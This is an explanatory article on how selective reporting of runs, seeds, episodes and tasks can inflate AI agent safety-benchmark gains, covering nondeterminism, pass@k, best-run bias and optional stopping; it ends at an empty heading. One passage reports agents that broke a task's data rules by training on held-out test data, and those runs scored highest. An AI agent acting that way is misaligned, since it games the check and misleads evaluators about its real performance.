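# Selective reporting of runs and seeds in agent benchmark results

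## Runs, seeds and scores in agent evaluation

Selective reporting is the practice of publishing some of a study's results and leaving out others because of how they came out. It occurs wherever researchers work with noisy data, including in tests of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands, clicking through web pages or querying a database, step after step until it stops or runs out of time. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the outcome. Most benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds, but safety benchmarks measure how often it does something harmful or how often an attacker can make it do so. Developers who have trained a model to behave better, or built a defence around it, cite a fall in that rate as evidence that the change worked.

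An agent run twice on the same benchmark will usually get two different scores, and whoever runs it can choose which to publish. No study appears to have measured how much this has inflated published gains in agent safety. Concern about it rests on arithmetic, on measurements of how much agents' scores vary, and on audits of what papers disclose.

### From one episode to a score

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use a customer-support agent as an example in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one occasion to the next. An invented safety benchmark for a similar agent has 50 *tasks*. In each, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent has tools for looking up the order, checking whether the customer qualifies, issuing a credit and passing the case to a human. The benchmark counts the outcome as unsafe if the agent issues a credit without first checking that the customer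 qualifies.

An *episode* is one attempt at one task from start to finish. Many papers call it a run, a trial, a rollout or a trajectory. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop of steps. It starts each round of an episode by combining the instructions, the customer's message, the list of tools and whatever has happened so far into one text. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A component called the decoder picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model has written an action, such as a call to the order-lookup tool. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the next round begins. When the agent stops, the scoring rule marks the episode safe or unsafe.

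A *run* is one pass through all 50 tasks, and it gives one score. If 9 of the 50 episodes are unsafe, the *unsafe rate* is 18 percent. A second run of the same agent might produce 7 unsafe episodes, or 11. The spread of these scores is the *run-to-run variance*. If the developer then adds a defence and counts 7 unsafe episodes in a single run, the apparent *safety gain* is 4 percentage points, but run-to-run variance alone could explain it.

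### Why two identical runs differ

One source of variation is deliberate. Decoders usually sample, meaning they draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy calculation, the support agent's first action has a probability of 0.637 of being to look up the order, 0.202 to escalate the case, 0.142 to ask a clarifying question and 0.019 to deny the request. A sampling decoder will therefore choose something other than the lookup in more than a third of episodes, and every later step depends on that first action. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. Halving it in this example raises the lookup's probability to 0.869. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

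A single number, the *evaluation seed*, initializes the generator that produces the random draws. With the same seed, model, text, software and hardware, the output repeats exactly. A *training seed* does the same job during training, and changing it produces a different model, which adds a separate source of variation. In practice, fixing the evaluation seed or setting the temperature to 0 does not make an evaluation repeatable.

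*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times, which is enough to change the output when two tokens are almost tied. The lab sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Queens as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with New York City. After the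 researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how such flips affect scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so this is a difference of fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. When 32-bit arithmetic replaced 16-bit, the model's accuracy on AIME'24 no longer varied.

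The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads do their work. Thinking Machines Lab calls that account incomplete, because the same batch on the same machine gives the same answer every time, and attributes the variation to changes in server load. An evaluator who rents a model over the internet controls neither thread order nor server load. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described evaluation set-ups based on the false assumption that greedy decoding is reproducible.

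Tools and environments are the remaining source of variation. A web page may change, a database may time out, or a container (the sealed-off virtual computer in which the agent works) may run out of memory. The most careful measurement comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings for memory and processing power. From the strictest setting to no limit, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of failures due to infrastructure fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent. Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the success rate stayed within noise. Beyond that level, the agent began to solve tasks it previously could not, for instance by installing large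 software libraries that would not fit within a tighter limit.

That 6-point difference is between set-ups, so it is not strictly run-to-run variance, but it becomes part of that variance when an evaluator reruns an agent without holding the set-up fixed. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but did not quantify the effect. Benchmark maintainers can address the resource problem, as Terminal-Bench did in version 4.0 by recalibrating the resources for each task with Anthropic's method. It found fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

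An agent's scores can vary between runs even in a perfectly controlled environment. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, restored every application to the same starting state before each episode. In three attempts at one task, an employee's grievance case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 out of 1.

### How far scores move

The largest direct measurement of run-to-run variance in agents is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project and automated tests check whether it has. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model, which they ran on its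 maker's servers. They ran each model in two scaffolds: R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, and nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote so that no model could have trained on it. They tested each model in each scaffold at the temperature its makers recommend and again at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these twelve configurations produced 60,000 episodes.

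The table gives the mean share of tasks solved in each configuration, with the standard deviation across its ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
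| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs in each configuration scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored between 21.4 and 26.4 percent. The range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is better for comparisons with other studies. The median standard deviation across configurations was 1.5 points. A paper that reports an improvement of two or three points from one run of each agent may be reporting noise. At this level of variance, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference reliably.

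The right-hand column shows that temperature 0 does not make agents repeatable. It did not reduce the spread, and Bjarnason and colleagues observe that the spread sometimes grew. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the spread.

They also compared episodes on the same task token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1 percent of the record. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so greedy decoding delays the split but does not prevent it. In one pair of episodes, both at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages of results. Its outputs were identical for 93 tokens, but at the 94th it began to write in one episode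 that it would search for the relevant class and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first episode, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

These were open-weight coding models, well behind the best agents of late 2026, and a stronger agent's scores can vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer work. Four runs scored 91.6 percent and one scored 87.6. On 48 of the 50 tasks, the score was the same every time. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at each task will vary little, but two tasks were still enough to put one run 4 points below the rest.

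An agent's overall score can also vary less between runs than its scores on individual tasks, because ups and downs on separate tasks cancel in the total. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score across three rounds was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, while its reward on any one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The ranking of the eight agents still hardly changed from round to round, since noise of this size matters only when the gaps between agents are narrow. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares many agent configurations on scientific data problems, run-to-run noise accounted for about 54 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, more than all the differences between configurations combined.

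None of these is a safety benchmark, but the same mechanism applies there too, since a stray token that sends an agent to the wrong file could also make it skip an eligibility check. Evaluators can't assume the effect is the same size, so they have to measure it on each benchmark.

### Several attempts at the same task

An agent's repeated attempts at a task can be scored in more than one way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between having one attempt, having retries available and being consistent across all attempts. The usual measures for these are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds; pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

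Suppose an agent has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded. To estimate the two measures for some *k* no larger than *m*, count the ways of picking *k* attempts out of the *m*, and ask what share of those picks contains at least one success, or nothing but successes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

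The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For *k* = 1 both formulas reduce to *c*/*m*, the plain success rate.

The same ten attempts can produce three different scores. If three of them succeed, pass@1 is 0.30. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain only failures and 3 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07.

The gaps are just as wide with real agents. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent all five times. The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 percentage points.

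These metrics are easy to mix up in safety work. Pass@k is the flattering metric when "success" means that the agent finished its job, but the alarming one when it means that an attack worked, because a real attacker can try again. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The same agent under the same attack may have a rate of 30 percent with one attempt and 53 percent with two. A defence tested with one attempt per attack will therefore look better than an equally good one tested with two. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper reports how many attempts it allows.

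### Noise and selection

Two kinds of noise and one kind of bias can make benchmark scores unreliable. People often conflate the three, but it helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

The noise discussed so far comes from rerunning the same tasks. A second kind comes from the choice of tasks. A benchmark's 50 refund requests are a sample of all the requests it could have included, and a different 50 would have given a different score even with a perfectly repeatable agent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first kind prediction noise and the second data noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total variance.

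Suppose the agent in the invented benchmark never misbehaves on 30 of the 50 tasks, misbehaves with probability 0.3 on 15 of them and with probability 0.9 on the other 5. The expected number of unsafe episodes is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, which matches the 18 percent in the first run. An episode with probability *p* of being unsafe contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the count, so the variance is 15 × 0.21 + 5 × 0.09 = 3.6. The standard deviation from rerunning is therefore 1.9 episodes, or 3.8 percentage points. If the 50 tasks are a random draw from a large pool with the same mixture, the choice of tasks adds a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The combined standard deviation is 5.4 points, because the variances add. Averaging ten runs on the same tasks reduces the rerun noise from 3.8 to 1.2 points but leaves the task noise at 3.9. The total is still 4.1 points, so ten times as much computation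 removes about a quarter of the uncertainty.

Real figures are similar. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a success rate of 34.4 percent on 500 tasks implies a total standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Variation between the ten runs of Bjarnason and colleagues accounts for 1.5 points and, because variances add, the choice of tasks accounts for roughly another 1.5. Using more tasks reduces the second part. Comparing two agents task by task on the same set also reduces it, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted.

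Rerun noise pushes a score up as often as down, and a reader who knows its size can allow for it. Selective reporting biases the score in one direction. If a developer makes several runs and publishes only the one with the lowest unsafe rate, the published rate is too low on average, and readers can't tell from it how many runs were made. Averaging all the runs would reduce the noise, but picking the best of a larger number of runs increases the bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results.

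*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) coined the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the choices a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which cases to exclude and which outcome to report. Each option may be defensible, but the paper's simulations showed that a few such choices together, guided by the results, produce false positives far more often than the statistical test's nominal 5 percent rate. Agent evaluations leave at least as many choices open, including the temperature, the scaffold, the memory limit, the treatment of crashed episodes and the number of attempts, and few of these have a single right answer.

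Selective reporting does not require an intent to deceive. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, pointed out that researchers who carry out only one analysis can still have the problem if different data would have led them to a different analysis. For example, a team might expect its new defence to work on the refund benchmark, but get an unsafe rate of 24 percent on the first run. Surprised, the team reads the logs, finds that the eligibility tool crashed in several episodes, repairs it and runs the benchmark again. Had the first run given 12 percent, nobody would have opened the logs, and the crashes would have stayed in the data. The team acted honestly and was right to repair the tool, but it replaced the first score because that score was worse than expected.

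## Reporting the best run, or rerunning until a run looks good

*Best-run reporting* means making several runs and presenting the most favourable one as if it were typical. This misleads readers because the run was chosen for its score.

Pass@*k* also gives credit for the best of several attempts, but it does so for each task separately, and readers who know the metric know that it uses *k* attempts. Publishing DeepSWE-preview's 52.9 percent in R2E-Gym as pass@5 is accurate. The model solved 37.0 percent of tasks in the best of the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, and 34.4 percent on average. Publishing 37.0 percent as pass@1 would be best-run reporting, even though it is lower than the pass@5 score.

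An agent can also make several attempts at a task and submit one of them. If it chooses using its own tests or a second model, without the benchmark's answer key, the score describes a system that users could run themselves if they paid for the extra attempts. If the developer chooses using the answer key, users can't repeat the choice. A developer can also choose a run before anyone knows its score. Committing in advance to publish the third of five runs, for example, wastes some computation but leaves the published score unbiased.

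*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse after a search over prompts or programs: which candidate scored highest on the items used in the search, and how well the whole procedure, including the search, would do on new items. Without a search, both questions have the same answer. After a search, the winning score shows only which candidate won, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the system needs to know how well it does on new items.

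### How far the best of several runs moves

If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* runs lies on average *c*ₙ standard deviations from the mean, where

$$c_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*z*) is the probability of a draw below *z*. The expression *n*φ(*z*)Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the largest draw, because any of the *n* draws can land at *z* and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. For unsafe rates, where lower is better, the expected best run is the same distance below the mean. A common shortcut, √(2 ln *n*), is much too large for small numbers of runs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four draws, while the correct value is 1.03.

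Suppose an old model and a new one both have a true unsafe rate of 10 percent, and that this is their chance of misbehaving in each of 200 episodes. The standard deviation of a run's unsafe rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The developer runs the old model once and gets 10 percent on average, but runs the new model several times and publishes the best run. The table shows the average unsafe rate published for the new model.

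| Runs made | Standard deviations below the mean | Average published unsafe rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.8% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% | 33% |

If a developer picks the best of five runs, the new model appears to misbehave a quarter less often than the old one, even though the two are equally safe. Most of the effect comes from the first few runs, so a developer doesn't need a large budget to produce it.

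The gap widens if the developer also reports the old model's worst run. The worst of five runs of the old model averages 12.5 percent, so a fall to 7.5 percent looks like a 40 percent reduction. A significance test offers little protection. A standard test at the 5 percent level treats a gap of 5.9 points between two such runs as significant. With one run of each model, chance produces a gap that large in the new model's favour about 2.5 percent of the time. This rises to about 9 percent if the developer picks the best of five runs of the new model, and to about 31 percent if the developer also picks the worst of five runs of the old one.

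A baseline run can also be unlucky without anyone having selected it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led the baseline by 0.054. The lead came from a single task, where one unusually low baseline score had created a gap of 0.300. After three new runs of each configuration, the two scored the same on that task every time, and the overall lead was 0.0035.

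An average is still biased if the developer chooses which runs go into it. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates a researcher who draws ten training runs, keeps the best three for a "proposed" method and compares them with three random runs of a "baseline". All the runs come from the same pool of 500, so the proposed method has no real advantage. The mean of the best three of ten normal scores is, on average, 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean, nearly as far as the best of five.

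### Why only some tasks matter

The example assumed that every episode had the same chance of going wrong. In practice, an agent handles some tasks safely every time and fails others every time, which leaves less room for selection. If task *i* goes wrong with probability *p*ᵢ, and the *N* episodes in a run are independent, the variance of the number of unsafe episodes is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=N\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

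where *p̄* is the average probability. A task with a probability of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum on the left. A task at 0.5 adds 0.25, the most possible. Choosing among runs can therefore gain only from tasks whose outcome varies.

Three agents can have the same average unsafe rate, 10 percent on 200 tasks, but differ in how much their best of five runs improves on it. The first has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving on every task, and its best of five runs averages 7.5 percent, as before. The second always misbehaves on 10 tasks, does so half the time on 20, and never does on the other 170. Its unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, and its best of five averages 8.7 percent. The third always misbehaves on 20 tasks and never on the other 180, so every run gives exactly 10 percent and reporting the best one makes no difference.

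The right-hand side of the equation shows that, for a given average, the variance is largest when the probabilities are equal. The 2.1 points in the example are therefore an upper limit for independent episodes. A fault that affects many episodes of one run, such as an overloaded server, can raise the variation above that limit.

### Choosing among versions

Every run of one agent on a fixed benchmark uses the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks affects all the runs alike. When a developer chooses among different agents or versions of a defence, that luck affects them differently, because some happen to suit those tasks better.

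Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much public leaderboards overstate the top score by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. Ranking noisy scores can cause this overstatement even when nobody hides any results. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2 percent, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, their correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The overstatement shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so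 quadrupling the tasks about halves it.

The bias can build up when software improves an agent by proposing changes and keeping the ones that score better. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, classifying banking queries and solving school arithmetic problems. In a preregistered experiment, they reused one small set of items to choose among rewrites and kept a separate set to check the result. With 16 items for choosing, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate set. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. For GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used prompt optimizers, the gap with 16 items was as much as 26 and 7 points, respectively. None of the tasks was an agent-safety benchmark, but a developer who adjusts the wording of a defence against a small set of attacks, and then quotes the score on those attacks, follows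 the same procedure.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) used 1,965 tabular datasets to compare the best of several training seeds with the average. Roth measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For random forests, which involve random choices during training, the best of 5 seeds exceeded the average by 0.012 and the best of 100 by 0.026. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

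The gain also fell as datasets grew. In a separate experiment it was 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Roth concludes that seed selection stops mattering at about 5,000 rows. However, the figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a smaller group of larger datasets, which weakens the evidence for that threshold. Noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would have left a gain of about 0.037 at 5,000 rows, so part of the drop may come from the change of datasets.

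### Keeping the best result and ranking agents

Keeping the best of several attempts can be sensible, depending on what the developer keeps. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that trains a model to predict whether a flight will leave late. The agents could test their changes on 100,000 labelled flights, and the researchers scored each delivered program by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. In the main experiment, they ran each of six scaffold-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The benchmark is a single task, so each run is a single episode.

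The average scores of the six pairings of model and scaffold lay within 0.0095 of each other, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a typical pairing. When the researchers compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws. They estimated that each pairing needs 16*s*²/*d*² runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* at the 5 percent significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. For the widest gap between scaffolds on each of two models in the study, the formula gives 39 and 113 runs per pairing.

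Yet choosing the best of three attempts was enough to get a better flight predictor. The researchers rejected any program that broke the task's data rules and kept the one that did best on the 100,000 labelled flights. On the hidden flights, the median score rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with the best of three and 0.7548 with the best of ten. Selection worked because the chosen program stays the same. When the researchers retrained delivered programs from scratch, the scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002. A safety run only records what the agent did in 200 episodes, so choosing the best run doesn't change how often the agent will act unsafely once deployed.

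In the same data, reporting only the best run could easily reverse a ranking. The weakest pairing's median best-of-three score was 0.7460, slightly above the strongest pairing's average of 0.7456. A developer who compared the weakest pairing's best of three runs with the strongest pairing's average would typically have erased the largest difference in the experiment.

Choosing by score alone also favoured runs that broke the data rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, for instance by training on the labelled flights meant only for testing, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Selection can favour faulty runs in safety tests in the same way. If the refund agent's credit tool crashes, the agent cannot issue an improper credit, and the run looks unusually safe.

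These effect sizes come from one task, and the researchers devised their rule for keeping the best attempt after scoring the runs. On flights from the following year, the advantage of the best of three attempts over a single attempt shrank from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can also rerun an agent until a run looks good. This is a form of *optional stopping*, which means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 3 percent of episodes, independently each time. A run of 50 episodes has a 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 percent, chance of containing no unsafe episodes. If the developer makes up to five runs and stops at the first clean one, the chance of getting one rises to 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71 percent. The developer can then truthfully report that the agent did nothing unsafe in 50 episodes.

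Reporting every episode greatly reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. A developer who keeps going until a clean run appears, then pools all the episodes, will report 2.2 percent on average, which is still below 3 percent because the last run is always a clean one.

The same problem affects significance tests. Suppose two agents are equally safe and a developer tests the difference at the 5 percent level after each new batch of episodes, stopping as soon as the result is significant. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 that five equally spaced tests raise the false-positive rate to 14.2 percent, and 100 tests raise it to 37.4 percent. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 8 percent for two tests and 19 percent for ten. Five tests on separate data would give a rate of 23 percent. The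 rate is lower for repeated tests because each one includes the data from the earlier ones. If the developer can keep testing without limit, a false positive is eventually certain.

*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* observes that researchers often see adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to increase a study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. More data does increase power, but it is an error to retest the hypothesis after each failure using a threshold meant for a single test.

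Pocock illustrates the difference with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks at the data, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. If this had been the only test, the result would have been significant at the 5 percent level. With five looks, the threshold is 1.58 percent, which the result did not meet. Pocock judged the advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

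Debugging only the disappointing runs, as the team with the refund benchmark did, works like optional stopping. Suppose a team tests the earlier agent, which has a true unsafe rate of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs. The team publishes any score below 10 percent, but after a higher one it makes a repair, reruns the benchmark and publishes the second score. Even if the repair has no effect, the published rate averages 9.2 percent. If the team repeats the process until a run comes out below 10 percent, the average is 8.3 percent.

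Repairing real faults also biases the results, because the team fixes faults that make the agent look dangerous but leaves in those that make it look safe, such as the crashed credit tool. The team can avoid this by inspecting good and bad runs by the same rule and rerunning the baseline as well after any repair.

Hu and Tang calculate how strong this kind of filter can be. Suppose a change makes an agent worse by exactly one standard error, the typical size of the measurement's error. If the developer keeps the change only when its measured effect is positive, the measurements of kept changes overstate the effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, which makes a harmful change look like a modest improvement.

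### Legitimate ways to look early

Checking results before an evaluation ends is often sensible, particularly when episodes are expensive. Medical statisticians have long had ways to do this without raising the false-positive rate. The simplest is to plan the checks and use a stricter significance threshold at each. In Pocock's scheme, a threshold of 1.58 percent at each of five checks, or 1.06 percent at each of ten, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent, as long as the researchers fix the number of checks in advance. McPherson had already urged in 1974 that trial protocols specify the number and timing of checks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

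The O'Brien–Fleming scheme, which *Sequential Analysis* also covers, requires very strong evidence early and keeps the final threshold close to that of a single test. With three looks, the test statistic must exceed 3.47, then 2.45, then 2.00, compared with 1.96 for a single test. In 1983, Lan and DeMets developed a more flexible method, alpha spending, which divides the permitted error rate among the looks as data arrive. Researchers can change the number and timing of looks along the way, as long as the results so far do not influence when they look.

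Other sequential tests allow a look after every episode. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a defense lowers an agent's unsafe rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, and draws a new task at random for each episode. The evaluator starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after each safe episode and by 0.05/0.10 after each unsafe one. The product is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed episodes are at 5 percent than at 10 percent. The evaluator stops and rejects the 10 percent rate if the product reaches 20.

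If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many episodes the evaluator runs. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* gives the general result that a likelihood ratio with a threshold of 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α at any stopping time. In this example, an agent that never misbehaves passes after 56 episodes, and each unsafe episode adds about 13 to the number of safe episodes needed. An agent with a true rate of 5 percent needs about 180 episodes on average to pass.

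A fresh confirmation run is the remedy that restricts a developer least. The developer can run the agent, debug it and choose among versions as much as it likes. It then freezes the agent, runs it once more and publishes that score, whatever it is. If the developer has only been rerunning one agent, it can reuse the original tasks. If it has used those tasks to choose among versions, the confirmation run needs new ones, since the chosen version may suit the old tasks by luck. The method no longer works if the developer repeats the confirmation run after a disappointing score.

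When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items they had never used for selection, the average overstatement disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues get more from a limited set of evaluation items by splitting it many times. They use one part of each split to decide how much weight each candidate receives and the other to measure the weighted result, then average over the splits. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned system was better than its default version.

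### The argument that selection inflates safety gains

The argument assumes that scores vary enough between runs for the choice of run to matter. Measurements on coding agents support this, with a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The strongest agents may vary much less, and an agent that behaves the same way every time gives no better run to select. Low variation limits the absolute difference that selection can make, but developers often describe safety gains as percentage reductions, and low rates vary a lot relative to their size. With 200 independent, equally risky episodes, the standard deviation is 21 percent of the rate when the true rate is 10 percent, and 70 percent when the true rate is 1 percent.

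Selection also requires developers to make more runs than they publish. Agent evaluations can be expensive, and Bjarnason and colleagues describe single-run scores as the norm, so many developers may have had only one run to publish. But developers who report one run may have made more, and readers usually can't check. Repeated runs are not always expensive, either. In the flight experiment, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost $8, although a benchmark with hundreds of long tasks would cost far more.

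The least supported premise is that the score influences which run a developer publishes. No study appears to have observed this in agent-safety work, and a developer might instead publish the first run, the latest or an average. But the premise is easily met, because it holds for any team that investigates bad results more carefully than good ones, even if the team never compares finished runs to pick the one it prefers.

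Even if developers select their best runs, this exaggerates a new method's gain only if the selection favours that method over the baseline. This happens when a developer repeatedly runs and adjusts its own defence but runs the baseline only once, or copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper. If the developer treats both the same way, the gain may not be exaggerated at all. Suppose a defence cuts the true unsafe rate from 30 to 10 percent, and the developer publishes the best of five 200-episode runs with and without it. The undefended agent's rate varies more between runs, so selection lowers it more, to 26.2 percent on average, against 7.5 percent for the defended agent. The published gain is then 18.7 points on average, less than the true 20.

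Finally, selection matters only if the error it introduces is large compared with the gains that developers claim. If the true attack success rate is 50 percent and each run tries 200 attacks once, the best of ten runs is about 5.4 points too low on average, so selection cannot explain a fall from 50 to 5 percent. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* raises a related objection, that optional stopping may have little net effect on how often findings replicate because it increases the chance of detecting real effects as well as false ones. This concerns whether an effect exists, and a real effect can still look larger than it is. Selection is most serious for claimed gains of a few points, or for large percentage reductions in rates that were already low. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical rise in the top score during 2025 was about the same size as the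 estimated overstatement. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for agent safety.

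## Choosing which tasks and which episodes count

Best-run reporting and optional stopping require extra runs, but a developer with only one run can still change the score by choosing what to count. The developer can leave out whole tasks, or single episodes that crashed, timed out or produced output the scoring program could not read. Either choice can change both the number of unsafe episodes and the total number of episodes used to calculate the unsafe rate. Many exclusions are justified and some are unavoidable, but they become selective reporting when the result influences the decision to exclude.

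### Leaving out tasks

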